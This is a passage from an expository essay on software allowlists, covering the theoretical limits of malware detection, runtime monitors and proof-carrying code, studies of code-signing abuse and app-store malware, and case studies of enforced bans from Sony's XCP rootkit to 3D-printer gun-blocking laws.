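The proofs are about a detector that always answers and is never wrong, and they assume a computer with unlimited memory. Evans points out that a real computer has a limited number of possible states. In principle, one could run a program until it either finished or returned to an earlier state, after which it would repeat itself forever. But a computer with only 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states. That number has more than 39,000 digits (Evans's essay gives 81, which must be a slip), so nobody could wait for the result.

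Accepting some mistakes is much more useful. The proofs show that a detector will be wrong about some programs, but not how many such programs there are or whether anyone will ever encounter them. Only measurements, such as those by Li and colleagues, can show that.

A detector can also refuse any program it cannot confirm is allowed. Suppose a computer should run only programs that eventually finish. No procedure can enforce this rule exactly, but Hamlen and colleagues note that a checker could admit only programs that finish within 100 steps. Such a checker never admits a program that runs forever, but it also refuses programs that would finish after more than 100 steps.

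A careful checker will find that some programs are harmless and others are harmful, but the theorems imply that for most bans on behaviour it will always leave some programs undecided, however good it becomes. The dispute over unknown programs therefore applies to these too. If the computer refuses to run them, it is applying default deny, even if its owner calls the checker a scanner. If it runs them, some forbidden programs may get through.

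*A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) offers another way out by changing what the detector tests. It reduces Cohen's program to a choice between two branches. If the detector forecasts danger, the program stops harmlessly, and if it forecasts safety, the program does something dangerous, so the forecast is always wrong. Bergstra and Ponse suggest testing only one branch, whose behaviour doesn't depend on the result. If that branch is safe, the computer runs it, and otherwise it runs the other one.

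A test for whether a program can do something dangerous provably exists if the program's behaviour has a fixed, finite number of states. The test follows every path through the behaviour and looks for a dangerous action, and the work grows in proportion to the number of states. No such test is possible if the program can use unlimited general memory, or if running forever counts as dangerous.

This could be useful for a small device such as a lift controller, which has few states. It helps much less with an ordinary computer, whose state includes everything in memory, because that brings back numbers like the one in Evans's example. The test also ends when the program first calls on something outside the system being assessed, and it treats the program as safe if nothing has gone wrong by then, so a program that began by downloading its instructions from an unknown source would pass.

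### Waiting until the program acts

Some bans are much easier to enforce if nobody has to predict what a program will do. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a ban on writing to a disk's boot sector, the small area that many older PCs read first when they start. A program that overwrites this area can stop the computer from starting or take control of it.

Suppose a program searches the whole numbers for one with some rare property, and overwrites the boot sector if it finds one. To judge this program in advance, a checker would have to determine whether the search will ever succeed. It could block every program that can write to the disk, but that would block word processors too. A monitor, which watches a program while it runs, can let the search continue and stop the program only if it is about to write to the boot sector.

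*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps a program takes and can only stop the program. The rule must say that some bad thing never happens, which computer scientists call a safety property. Such a rule must meet three conditions. The monitor must be able to judge each run without knowing what the program might have done in another run. Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can undo the violation. Any violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps.

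One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. It allows messages until then, and afterwards stops the program at the first attempt to send one. The monitor is simple, but somebody has to identify every way the program could send a message, and some of these may be obscure.

Such a monitor can't enforce some other sensible rules. One example is a rule that a shop's software must deliver whatever a customer has paid for. The monitor can prevent the software from doing anything else first, but it can't make the software deliver, since the program may stop. Nor can it enforce a rule that outsiders must learn nothing about a secret, because that depends on whether the program would have behaved differently with a different secret, and a single run can't show that. Monitors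 can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as the ban on sending messages after reading a file, but they also block harmless messages as a result.

Cohen thought that precise detection at run time was also impossible. His example was a compiler, a program that translates what a programmer writes into a form the computer can run. A compiler counts as a virus by his definition when it produces a new version of itself. Whether it does so depends on the text it receives, so detection would require recognising the viral text by its appearance, which his proof rules out. Juan Tapiador, in *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024), notes that Cohen needs this extra step because the contradictory virus defeats only detectors that examine a program without running it. Evans, however, sees no theoretical reason why a detector that watches behaviour couldn't be perfect.

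Whether the two conflict depends largely on what the ban forbids. A monitor can recognise a write to the boot sector just before it happens. But if the ban is on creating a file that will act as a virus when somebody opens it later, the monitor has to predict what the new file will do, and Cohen's proof applies again. Evans accepts that it is hard to define malicious behaviour precisely without also forbidding useful behaviour. For example, a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages could be malware or an ad blocker that the owner wants.

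A program can also be changed before it runs. A rewriter might insert a check before every disk write, so that the program carries its own monitor. Hamlen and colleagues show that rewriters can also enforce some rules that no monitor can. They imagine a secret file whose existence untrusted programs must not discover. Checking whether a program obeys this rule requires comparing its behaviour with and without the file, which no procedure can do in general. A rewriter can instead alter the program so that every list of files it receives leaves out the secret one. This prevents the program from reacting to the file and doesn't change its behaviour if it would have ignored the file anyway, so the rewriter doesn't need to determine whether the original program obeyed the rule.

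| Method | Rules it can enforce exactly | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis, which examines the program without running it | Those that a procedure can decide for every program | It has to refuse or misjudge some programs under any other rule |
| Monitoring | Nearly all of those, and many bans on particular acts, such as writing to the boot sector | It slows the program down and may stop it halfway through a job |
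| Rewriting | Everything that monitoring can enforce, and some further rules, such as hiding the secret file | People have to trust the rewriter, and the computer has to refuse programs that haven't been through it |

Hamlen and colleagues also showed that earlier work, including Schneider's, had overstated what monitors can do. Suppose a program declares that it will stop using a shared device, and the system then gives the device to another program and can't take it back. If the first program uses the device again, the monitor detects the violation only when both programs are using it. A monitor can wait until the last moment to intervene only if it can still prevent the harm at that point.

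These results give some support to Doctorow's claim that a computer can enforce a ban only with software that watches its owner. If nobody can tell in advance whether a program will do something forbidden, the list-keeper has to refuse many harmless programs or monitor programs while they run. Schneider's analysis also requires that the monitor can stop the program and that the program can't tamper with the monitor. When the ban is aimed at the owner, the owner mustn't be able to tamper with the monitor either, which is what Doctorow objects to. But a monitor that records whether a program has read a file doesn't have to be secret or report this to anyone. A ban on exact files needs no monitor, since the computer can check a program's hash before it starts.

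### Approvers face the same limits

An approver who wants to know what a submitted program will do has the same problem as a scanner, because the proofs apply to any procedure for judging programs, however people use the answer. A trial run doesn't solve the problem either, since an app can delay its harmful behaviour until the trial ends, as malware can in a scanner's sandbox.

More testing time can help a reviewer catch a forbidden program, but it may never be enough to approve a safe one. Suppose the reviewer runs a program on more and more inputs, and for longer and longer on each. If the program can ever write to the boot sector, this search will eventually reveal it. If it can't, the search may go on forever without showing that the program is safe to approve.

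Approvers have an advantage over scanners because they can refuse a program that is too complicated to understand and ask its author for a simpler version. A scanner on a customer's computer has to deal with the program as it is, usually within seconds.

Cohen looked for safety in restricting how programs reach and affect each other. His experiments had shown how quickly a virus could spread on a shared computer, even when its protection had no faults. In November 1983 he hid a virus in a new program for displaying file structures and announced the program on the computer's bulletin board. In all five trials, the virus gave him complete control of the system, taking less than half an hour on average and under five minutes in the shortest trial. The virus needed no special powers because it could use the permissions of anyone who ran an infected program.

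He found that a virus can spread widely only if people share information, can pass on what they receive, and have computers that can treat it as instructions. Removing any one of these conditions limits the damage.

Without sharing, a virus can't leave the group of users where it started. Cohen called this isolationism and considered it the only policy that anyone could prove safe at the time, but people who adopt it can't benefit from each other's work. A milder restriction lets Alice run programs that Bob wrote but not programs that Bob received from Carol. Alice then has to trust Bob, but not his judgement of other people. A system can also give up general interpretation, so that it never treats what it receives as instructions. A mail terminal that can only display messages is an example, though nobody could write software on it.

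Cohen thought that only limited sharing was of much practical interest, but tracking exactly which information has influenced which file takes too much computation. A real system therefore has to make cautious guesses. Each wrong guess blocks some harmless sharing, so over time the system moves closer to isolation.

An allowlist of hashes is a strict form of limited sharing. It works well against the viruses that Cohen studied, because they spread by altering programs, which changes the programs' hashes. Interpreters are again a weakness, because, as Cohen pointed out, a virus can infect the programs that an interpreter runs even if nobody can alter the interpreter itself. His examples were languages such as BASIC and LISP, but a virus can infect spreadsheet macros in the same way. Unless the allowlist also covers macros, a virus can spread from one spreadsheet to another without changing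 the hash of any approved program.

### Asking the author for a proof

Proof-carrying code makes the author do the difficult part. Necula and Lee designed it for an operating system that has to run other people's code inside its kernel. It works in three steps:

1. The kernel's makers publish a safety policy, which is a precise rule about what the code may do. For example, it might say which parts of the memory the code may read and change.
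2. The author supplies the program together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The kernel checks the proof before running the program. If the proof is valid, the program runs at full speed without a monitor. Otherwise, the kernel refuses it.

Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is routine, because the computer only has to confirm that each step follows from the earlier ones. Unlike a code signature, a valid proof shows that the program obeys the policy whoever wrote it, so the kernel doesn't have to identify the author and no company has to approve the program. If somebody alters the program later, either the proof no longer fits and the kernel rejects the program, or the proof still fits and the altered program also obeys the policy.

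This is a default-deny system, since a program without a proof doesn't run, but anyone who can supply a proof can get a program accepted. It therefore avoids part of Zittrain's objection to allowlists, that a person with a new idea needs an approver's consent.

The theorems still apply, so for a rule like the boot-sector ban, some programs that obey the rule will have no proof that the kernel can accept. If they all had one, a computer could settle every case by searching through all possible proofs while also running the program on more and more inputs, looking for a violation. One search or the other would eventually succeed, making the question decidable and contradicting the theorems. Proof-carrying code therefore refuses every program that comes without a valid proof, including some harmless ones.

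Necula and Lee found that producing the proofs was the main practical difficulty. They tested the idea on packet filters, small programs that choose which network traffic an application receives. They wrote several filters by hand and used a tool to generate the proofs. Schneider reports that for certain policies a compiler can now produce the proof automatically, if the programmer uses a suitable language. Hamlen combined proofs with rewriting in his doctoral dissertation. He built a rewriter for Microsoft's .NET system that comes with a formal proof that the programs it produces obey the policy, so users don't have to trust the rewriter.

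A proof covers only the rules in the policy, and somebody has to write those rules precisely. A rule that a program may not access another program's memory is fairly easy to write. But a program could provably obey this rule and still ask the user for a bank password and send it to a thief.

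## How well approval works in practice

Approval systems in everyday use mostly rely on signatures and don't require proofs from software authors. The success of a signature-based system depends on how often harmful programs carry signatures that the machine accepts, and on how soon the machine stops accepting those signatures. Researchers have measured both on Windows, and they have good data on where Android phones get unwanted apps. For Macs, they have only individual cases.

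### What a signature proves

A valid signature identifies the signer and rules out later changes, but it doesn't show that the program is harmless. The Induc virus, for example, infected the computers of Delphi programmers and copied itself into whatever they built. Some of them signed and released the infected programs. Each signature was genuine, and the named company had made the program. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) reported Induc on 93,016 computers, only 180 of which belonged to Delphi programmers.

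### Signed malware on Windows

Kim, Kwon and Dumitras started with antivirus reports on 10.9 million computers. About one in 67 of the detected files had a signature, but many of these were adware, whose makers often sign under their own names. To isolate real malware, they counted a file only if at least 20 antivirus products flagged it and few called it merely unwanted. Of the 325 files left, 136 had malformed signatures, usually because the attacker had copied the signature from another program. The other 189 had correct signatures, made with 111 certificates.

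Because the test was strict, 189 is a poor estimate of the total. Lowering the threshold to five products raised the malware count to 1,136. The study is more useful for its account of how attackers got the certificates than for its estimate of the total.

| How the attacker got the signature | Certificates | Revoked by 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Stole a software maker's key | 72 | 11 |
| Impersonated a real company | 22 | 9 |
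| Used a shell company | 5 | 4 |
| Infected a developer's computer, or unclear | 12 | 3 |

Certificate authorities revoked stolen certificates least often, probably because the rightful owner had used the same certificate to sign good software. Many owners also don't know about the theft. Of the eight who replied to the researchers, five had been unaware of any abuse. One thought the key might have leaked because every developer in the company could use the machines that held it.

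Signatures can also cause scanners to miss malware, because some scanners skip signed files to save time. The researchers gave ransomware samples signatures that didn't match the files, and 34 antivirus products missed at least one sample they had caught without a signature. An allowlist that accepts signatures without checking them properly can therefore let through malware that a blocklist would have caught.

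Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a far larger scale in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, collecting 1.33 million signed malware files, most signed after 2017. In 82% of these the signature was invalid, which Windows can detect. But 228,206 files had signatures made with certificates from recognised authorities, and Windows treats such files like any others from a verified developer. On average, 51 days passed between the signing of a malware file and its first detection on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of scanners.

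Neither study shows what share of all signed programs is harmful, because both started with files that scanners had already caught. They do show that attackers can regularly get valid signatures, and that the problem goes well beyond a few famous cases such as Stuxnet.

### Withdrawing approval

Revocation is harder for programs than for websites because of timestamps. A certificate typically lasts one to three years, and software makers don't want to re-sign every old program when a certificate expires. To avoid this, an independent service can certify when the maker signed a program, and Windows will accept the signature indefinitely if the certificate was valid at that time. Malware writers use the same service, so their signatures can also remain valid after the certificate expires.

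An authority that revokes a certificate has to choose the date from which the revocation applies. Suppose a thief uses a stolen certificate to sign malware in March. The authority learns of the theft in September and guesses that it happened in June, so the signature on the March malware stays valid. If the authority instead dates the revocation from the day it issued the certificate, it also disables everything the rightful owner signed with it.

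Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *The Broken Shield*, checked 215 revocation lists daily for about five months to see when authorities added certificates. For 254 certificates used to sign malware, revocation came an average of 171 days after a scanner first detected the malware. The median was 38 days. Industry rules allow seven days from when the authority is alerted. These figures understate the problem because they exclude certificates that were never revoked. Wrong dates on another 62 certificates left 402 malware files valid after revocation.

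The 2018 study also estimated how many abused certificates nobody had noticed, using a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose one observer finds 100 abused certificates, another finds 80, and 20 are on both lists. The second observer has found a fifth of the first one's certificates. If the two searched independently, the second observer has probably found about a fifth of all abused certificates, so the total would be about 400. In general the estimate is *n*₁*n*₂/*p*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the two counts and *p* is the overlap. Using data from Symantec and VirusTotal, Kim and colleagues estimated that between 1,004 and 1,786 abused certificates were in use and unrevoked at any one time, about 2.7 times as many as they could see. The true number was probably higher, because security companies share samples, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

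Revocation does not seem to have improved since 2017. Zhao and colleagues found that authorities had revoked 17.6% of the 11,797 certificates that had signed malware, compared with 24% (27 of 111) in 2017. The earlier sample was so small that the true rate then could have been anywhere from about 17% to 33%, so the apparent decline may be chance. Either way, 91,346 of the 228,206 malware files still passed Microsoft's signature check, which includes a check for revocation.

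Some of these certificates can no longer be revoked. Windows expects an authority to sign its revocation list with the same intermediate certificate that issued the abused one. When the intermediate certificate expires, the authority may have to destroy that certificate's key and then can't sign a new list, but timestamped malware remains valid. Zhao and colleagues call the abused certificates "ghost certificates" and found that 3,789 of the 9,725 unrevoked ones (39%) met these conditions. One large authority confirmed that, for this reason, it couldn't revoke a certificate they had reported. The number of such certificates will grow, since every intermediate certificate eventually expires.

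Attackers also return under new names. After Sectigo, a certificate authority, revoked one attacker's first two certificates, the attacker got 16 more from it under false identities. Other attackers add or remove a full stop in a company's name, or replace a capital I with a lowercase L. Any register of developers, including Google's, deters repeat offenders only if the registrar can recognise them.

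### Signatures for sale

Zhao and colleagues, whose data ends in 2024, found unusually few Microsoft certificates in malware and suggested that Microsoft had been very effective at preventing abuse. By May 2025, however, a criminal group was selling signatures made with Microsoft's signing service. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that the group charged customers $5,000 to $9,000 to sign harmful files. The group had very probably passed Microsoft's identity checks by using the stolen identities of people in the United States and Canada. Its customers disguised malware as familiar programs such as Microsoft Teams, and some later installed ransomware.

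The certificates were valid for only 72 hours. A short life limits how much an attacker can sign with one certificate, and it lets Microsoft revoke that certificate without disabling years of good software. But the group kept getting new ones, over a thousand in all. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) says that the operators kept adapting as Microsoft closed their accounts and revoked their certificates. Microsoft shut down much of the operation in May 2026, about a year after it began.

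That did not end the trade. Rogue Authority's *A signed “photo” that installs Python* (2026) describes November malware signed with another three-day Microsoft certificate, which Microsoft has since revoked. Rogue Authority's *A font with no letters* (2026) describes December malware that reappeared under a second signer's name after the first certificate was revoked. An AI agent writes the Rogue Authority blog's analyses, so the details deserve some caution, but both cases fit the pattern in the larger studies.

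An attacker can also target the certificate authority itself. In April 2026 somebody sent DigiCert's support staff a harmful file disguised as a customer's screenshot. According to SecurityWeek, it infected two computers, and DigiCert discovered one infection the next day but the other only on 14 April. The attacker used the support system to collect codes for certificates that DigiCert had already approved for real customers. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, and CyberInsider reports that 27 were linked to the attacker. Outsiders had spotted 11 of these in use, and DigiCert found the other 16.

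DigiCert's response was much better than the average in 2017. According to SANS, it revoked the certificates within 24 hours of discovering them and dated each revocation to the day of issue, so no malware signatures made with them stayed valid. Shortly afterwards, a faulty update led Microsoft Defender to flag legitimate DigiCert certificates as harmful and remove some of them from customers' computers, according to DigiCert's *Certificate Management 05-04-2026* (2026).

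### Malware with Apple's ticket

Apple scans a program before issuing a notarization ticket, so a ticket should be better evidence that the program is safe than a signature alone. Attackers have still obtained tickets, and the time Apple took to withdraw them has varied greatly.

On 28 August 2020 the security researcher Patrick Wardle reported that Apple had notarized copies of Shlayer, a program that installs adware. A site imitating that of a popular programming tool was offering them. Apple revoked the developer's certificate the same day. By 30 August the site was offering new notarized copies signed by a different developer, and Apple withdrew its approval of those too.

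ChillyHell, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a Mac, passed Apple's notarization in 2021 and kept its approval until the security company Jamf described it in September 2025. Apple then revoked the developer certificates. In November 2024, Jamf reported other notarized malware, which it linked to North Korea. Apple had already revoked the signatures when that report came out.

In December 2025 Jamf found an Apple-notarized app that installed MacSync, a password stealer. The app downloaded the harmful part from the internet after it started. The file Apple scanned did not contain that part, so more careful scanning of submitted files would not have been enough to catch it. Apple revoked the app's certificate after Jamf's report.

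These cases suggest that Apple acts quickly once somebody reports a harmful program, but that a program nobody reports can keep its ticket for years. They aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, because Apple hasn't published how many programs it refuses to notarize or how many tickets it later withdraws, and outsiders know only about the malware that somebody found.

### Where unwanted Android apps come from

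*How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) uses records from June to September 2019 from 12 million Android devices whose owners used a security company's app and had agreed to share data. The records often showed which program had installed each app. The researchers called an app unwanted if at least four antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged it, so the term covers adware and other nuisances as well as malware. They had VirusTotal reports for only 13% of the app files and counted the rest as harmless, so their totals for unwanted apps are probably too low.

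Google Play accounted for 87% of all installs and 67% of unwanted ones. It was the largest source of unwanted apps because it is so much bigger than the other sources, although it had the lowest rate of unwanted apps of any large source. The table applies the measured shares to an imaginary 100,000 installs, of which 1,000 are unwanted. The last column gives the study's own measure, which counts each different app file once, no matter how many people install it.

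| Source | Installs | Unwanted installs | Unwanted share of installs | Unwanted share of app files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87,200 | 675 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Other app stores | 5,700 | 104 | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| Restored backups and copied phones | 2,000 | 48 | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Files installed mostly by hand | 700 | 105 | 15% | 2.4% |
| Apps from phone makers and networks | 400 | 60 | 15% | 1.2% |

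The measured risk depends heavily on whether one counts files or installs. Other app stores were about five times as risky as Play by file, but only a little over twice as risky by install. For apps that people installed by hand, the gap was wider by install: they were four times as risky by file and about 19 times by install. Some of those people may have known what they were getting, since an app that scanners flag can still do something its user wants.

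The other stores also differed widely. About 0.7% of the files from Amazon's store were unwanted, close to Play's rate, compared with 11.7% from Huawei's and 10.5% from the Iranian store Bazaar. The quality of the approver evidently matters more than whether there is one. Phone makers and mobile networks did badly at approving apps for their own devices, perhaps because some of them take money to install apps. Phone-copying tools also carried unwanted apps over to new phones.

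Signatures did little to protect these phones. Most Android developers make their own certificates, so a signature shows that an update comes from whoever signed the last version but doesn't identify the signer. About 1.8 million of the 12 million devices had apps signed with test keys that anyone can download. Google's developer register addresses this weakness by tying keys to people.

Google reported in its security review for 2018 that 0.08% of devices that used only Play had a potentially harmful app, and that devices with apps from elsewhere were affected eight times as often. Google's term covers spyware, fraud and the like but leaves out much of the adware that Kotzias and colleagues counted, which partly explains why they found unwanted apps on a much higher share of devices, 18% over four months. In August 2025 Google said it had found over 50 times more malware from "internet-sideloaded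 sources" than on Play, and by March 2026 its figure was 90 times. Google has used similar wording elsewhere to mean browsers, messaging apps and file managers, so these two figures may leave out rival app stores.

The ratios of 2, 5, 8, 19 and 90 don't necessarily contradict one another, because they measure different things in different years. Google uses its own scanning both to decide what may enter Play and to count the malware there, a weakness that the independent study avoids. If Google's scanners miss a harmful app, the app can enter the store and be counted as clean. This makes Play look safer than it is, though probably not by enough to reverse the comparison.

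### Approved programs that run other programs

An allowlist is much weaker if it approves an interpreter without controlling what the interpreter reads. The malware that Rogue Authority described in November included a genuine, properly signed copy of Python, a widely used interpreter. An attacker's server then sent it instructions. An allowlist that approves software signed by Python's makers would accept the interpreter, and a check on programs alone would not cover the instructions.

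Attackers can also use approved programs other than interpreters to get round an allowlist. Microsoft publishes a list of its own signed programs that administrators should consider blocking for this reason. Most offices never need these programs, but programmers often do. The list is another blocklist inside an approval system and, like any blocklist, it covers only what somebody has already discovered.

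Since Linux 6.14, released in March 2025, an interpreter can instead check whether the kernel would allow a script to run as a program. The kernel applies its usual rules, which can include an allowlist, and returns the result without running the script. An administrator can turn on one setting that tells interpreters to refuse any script the kernel rejects, and another that tells them to refuse commands that don't come from a file, such as typed ones.

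The kernel can't force an interpreter to check whether a script is approved before running it. The interpreter's developers have to add that check, and older versions will keep running scripts without it. An allowlist can deal with this by approving only interpreters that make the check. Similarly, PowerShell, the main Windows tool for administrators, restricts unapproved scripts when an allowlist is in force.

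Approval is harder to enforce when a script passes the check and then fetches more instructions from the internet. The interpreter can run these from memory without opening another file, so the kernel has nothing to check. An administrator can limit the damage by restricting which files and network addresses the script can reach, but this controls what a program may do rather than which programs may run.

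### Programs written on the spot

People can now describe a small program to an AI system and have it a minute later. The program's hash is on no list, and no reviewer has seen it. Most such programs are harmless, so they make it harder to justify refusing every unknown program, as an allowlist does. In the earlier example of 100 unknown programs, 4 were harmful, so refusing them all was worthwhile if one harmful program did more damage than 24 wrong refusals. Suppose the staff have an AI system write another 900 harmless programs. Refusing everything would then block 996 harmless programs to stop the same 4, so one harmful program would have to do more damage than 249 wrong refusals. If attackers also use AI and produce ten times as many harmful programs, that number falls back to about 25.

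An organisation could let the AI tool sign whatever it writes. The signature would show only that the tool wrote the program, and the tool will write many different programs for anyone who asks. Approving that signature is much like approving an interpreter. Running the new program in a confined space, without access to passwords or other people's files, is safer because nobody has to judge the program first. An AI system could also supply a proof that the program obeys a stated rule, as in Necula and Lee's scheme, but somebody would still have to write the rule.

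Apple has had to apply an older rule to apps that write software from a description. Its App Store guidelines forbid an app to download or run code that adds or changes features, with a narrow exception for apps that teach programming. In March 2026 *The Information* reported that Apple had held up updates to two such software-writing apps, Replit and Vibecode. Apple was reportedly close to accepting Replit's updates if the programs Replit generated opened in a web browser instead of inside the app.

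This is a reasonable compromise for security, because a browser already confines the code on web pages. It also protects Apple's position as the approver. If one approved app could produce and run any other app, people would need the App Store less, and Apple would have reviewed only the first app. Apple is less strict on the Mac, where people can normally run programs they build on their own machine without notarization.

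### A trial nobody seems to have run

The studies in this section count failures of approval, but none compares similar computers with and without an allowlist. An organisation could make that comparison with a randomised rollout. It would install the same control software everywhere, enforce the list in departments chosen at random, and leave the others in audit mode. It would then compare infections, blocked work and staff hours spent on maintenance. No such trial of allowlisting appears to have been published.

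If 2% of computers suffered a serious infection each year and the allowlist halved that, a trial would need about 2,300 computers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more in practice, because infections spread within a department and so aren't independent. Researchers have run security trials of this size. In one at UC San Diego's health system, they randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees to different kinds of training against fraudulent emails, and found that the training reduced failures by only 1.7%, much less than many people had assumed.

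Google could learn even more from its register of Android developers, since it controls when each phone starts to enforce the check. If it chose phones at random within each country and published the results for phones with and without the check, it could separate the register's effect from other causes. Instead, it began with whole countries, which it chose partly because fraudulent apps were a serious problem there, so a later fall in fraud might be due to the register, the banks or the police.

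## Whether banning one use of a computer requires spyware

Doctorow's best-known claim is that a computer built to run every program except one banned program must contain spyware. Since 2005, companies and governments have made several such computers or ordered others to make them, and these cases are the best available test of the claim.

Spyware inspects private material, hides itself, reports to somebody else, and stays on the computer when the owner wants it gone. A program can have some of these four properties without the others. A spelling checker, for example, reads private letters, but it needn't tell anyone what they contain, and the owner can switch it off. Doctorow's claim is therefore four claims, and some may be true while others are false.

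### A music CD that installed a rootkit

In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold millions of music CDs that installed copy-protection software called XCP on Windows PCs. XCP let people play the music and make a few copies, and was meant to stop other programs from copying the tracks. On 31 October 2005 the Windows expert Mark Russinovich reported finding XCP on his own computer while testing a tool that detects rootkits. XCP had altered Windows to hide any file or running program whose name began with "$sys$".

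Alex Halderman and Edward Felten analyzed Sony's software in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* (2006). It compared the programs running on the PC with a list of about 200 copying programs. When someone played a disc, it sent a Sony server a code that identified the album. It came with no uninstaller, and people who deleted its files by hand could disable their CD drive. Sony later offered an uninstaller, which left behind a component that any web page could use to run programs on the PC. By then, virus writers had begun to start their file names with "$sys$" so that Sony's software would hide the files.

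XCP had all four properties, but the ban on copying did not require all of them. The player sent its message to Sony's server to look for new pictures to display, which did nothing to prevent copying. The hiding was more closely related to preventing copying. Halderman and Felten argued that customers gain nothing from copy protection and will remove it if they can, which pushes its makers towards the methods of spyware. This is close to Doctorow's reasoning, and XCP is his strongest case.

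Hiding the software still did not make the ban work. Anyone who held down the Shift key while inserting the disc stopped Windows from starting the installer, and the software did nothing on a Mac. One computer without the software was enough to put the music on the internet for everyone.

### A filter for every new PC in China

In May 2009 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology ordered PC makers to supply a filter called Green Dam, either installed or on a disc, with every computer sold in the country from 1 July. The government presented it as a way to protect children from pornography.

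At the University of Michigan, Scott Wolchok, Randy Yao and Halderman examined the program and published *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System* that June. The program checked web addresses against a blocklist, looked for large areas of skin colour in pictures, and searched text for forbidden phrases, including text that people typed into other programs. The researchers decoded its word lists and found sexual phrases and also political ones, many about the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. They found serious security faults after less than a day of testing. An attacker could take control of the computer through a web page with an overlong address or by tampering with an update to the lists.

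Green Dam inspected a lot of private material, but it did not hide its presence. The Michigan researchers did not report that it sent users' activity to anyone. They found that its uninstaller worked, though it left some log files behind, so a parent with the password could remove the program. Its makers did hide the contents of its blocklist, which is how a filter announced for pornography could also secretly block political speech.

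The ministry postponed the order the day before it was due to take effect. In August 2009 the minister said people buying a home computer could choose whether to install the filter, but schools and internet cafés would still have to use it.

### Graphics cards that slowed one calculation

Graphics cards can do many simple calculations at once, which made them useful for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum as well as for playing games. By early 2021 miners were buying so many that gamers couldn't get them. Nvidia, the largest maker, announced that its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, while everything else ran normally. Nvidia sold separate cards to miners.

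Nvidia said only that its driver looked for specific attributes of the mining calculation. That calculation makes a huge number of small, scattered reads from the card's memory, which few other programs do. Enforcing the limit therefore didn't require reading anyone's documents or identifying the program that was running. Nvidia announced the limit before the card went on sale, and the card didn't need to report anything. To keep owners from removing the limit, Nvidia made the driver, the chip and the card's firmware check one another before the card would run at all.

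The limit began to fail within three weeks. In March 2021 Nvidia published a test version of the driver that accidentally left the limit out. It then sold revised cards that would not run with the old driver. That August a mining program called NBMiner restored about 70% of full speed on the revised cards, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released a program that restored full speed on most of them. The revised limit had held fully for about three months and at least partly for about a year. In September 2022 Ethereum stopped using mining, and Nvidia removed the limit the next month.

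The limiter is a clear counterexample to the claim that banning one use always requires spyware, because it neither hid itself nor reported to anyone. Its defeat also supports Doctorow's prediction that experts will break such bans and share the method. Miners had a strong financial reason to break the limit, and only one of them had to write a program that the rest could download.

### Software that refuses to open banknotes

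Photoshop, Adobe's image editor, has refused to open pictures of many banknotes since a version released in 2003. A group of central banks supplied the detection software, and Adobe built it in without telling customers, who discovered it and complained. Adobe confirmed in January 2004 that it had added the software. The central banks say the software cannot track what anyone does with a computer.

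Many copiers and printers make a similar check. According to GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, banknotes carry a pattern of small circles, and the firmware in most modern photocopiers, scanners and printers detects it and stops or distorts the copy. Photoshop seems to look for a different mark, since Steven Murdoch, a security researcher at Cambridge, found that it still refused images after he had removed the circles.

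The check has lasted for more than twenty years, although it is easy to avoid by using an older version of Photoshop or a free editor without the check. Most people never want to copy a banknote, so few have a reason to look for a way round it. The central banks also have an advantage over other list-keepers because they design the banknotes and can add a machine-readable mark. Nobody who designs an illegal gun will add a mark to help a printer refuse it. GNET concludes that marking gun files is unlikely to work, and suggests that firmware could look for the shapes of known designs instead.

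### What New York and California require

A 3D printer builds an object from thin layers of plastic or another material. A program called a slicer divides a digital model of the object into layers and turns them into a list of movements for the printer. The same cheap printer can make toys, spare parts and gun parts. New York and California now plan to require printers that can make everything except the gun parts.

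New York acted first, in a budget law that the governor signed on 27 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The law's text, in the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), requires a printer to have "blocking technology", which may be hardware, software or firmware. The technology must ensure that the printer "will not proceed to print any print job" until an algorithm has evaluated the file and determined it "not to be a printing file that would produce a firearm" or illegal parts of one. The definition of a printer includes machines that cut an object out of a solid block, so the law also covers computer-controlled milling machines.

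California's AB 2047, which Governor Newsom signed on 26 September 2026, uses almost the same definition. The enrolled text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) also requires an evaluation before every print job. Neither law specifies how the algorithm must work or how many mistakes it may make.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| What printers must refuse | Firearms, unfinished frames or receivers, other major components, and parts that turn a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun | Firearms and machine-gun conversion devices |
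| Who sets the standard | A working group of experts recommends one, and the state's criminal justice division then makes rules | The Department of Justice, after the standards body ASTM International publishes its own |
| If the technology isn't feasible | The state makes no rules until the group decides that it is | The state makes no rules unless ASTM's standards show that it is |
| When the sales ban begins | One year after the rules | One year after the rules |
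| Exemptions | Buyers with both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence | Printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry, and any others the department adds |

New York's working group has to meet within 90 days of the law taking effect and then has a year to make recommendations. The state has another nine months to write the rules. If each step took the full time, selling printers without the technology would become illegal around the middle of 2029. Under the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), the attorney general can ask a court to stop illegal sales, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue. A member of the gun industry can also be fined $5,000 for each product sold illegally. Licensed gunsmiths need written permission from the attorney general before buying an unrestricted printer.

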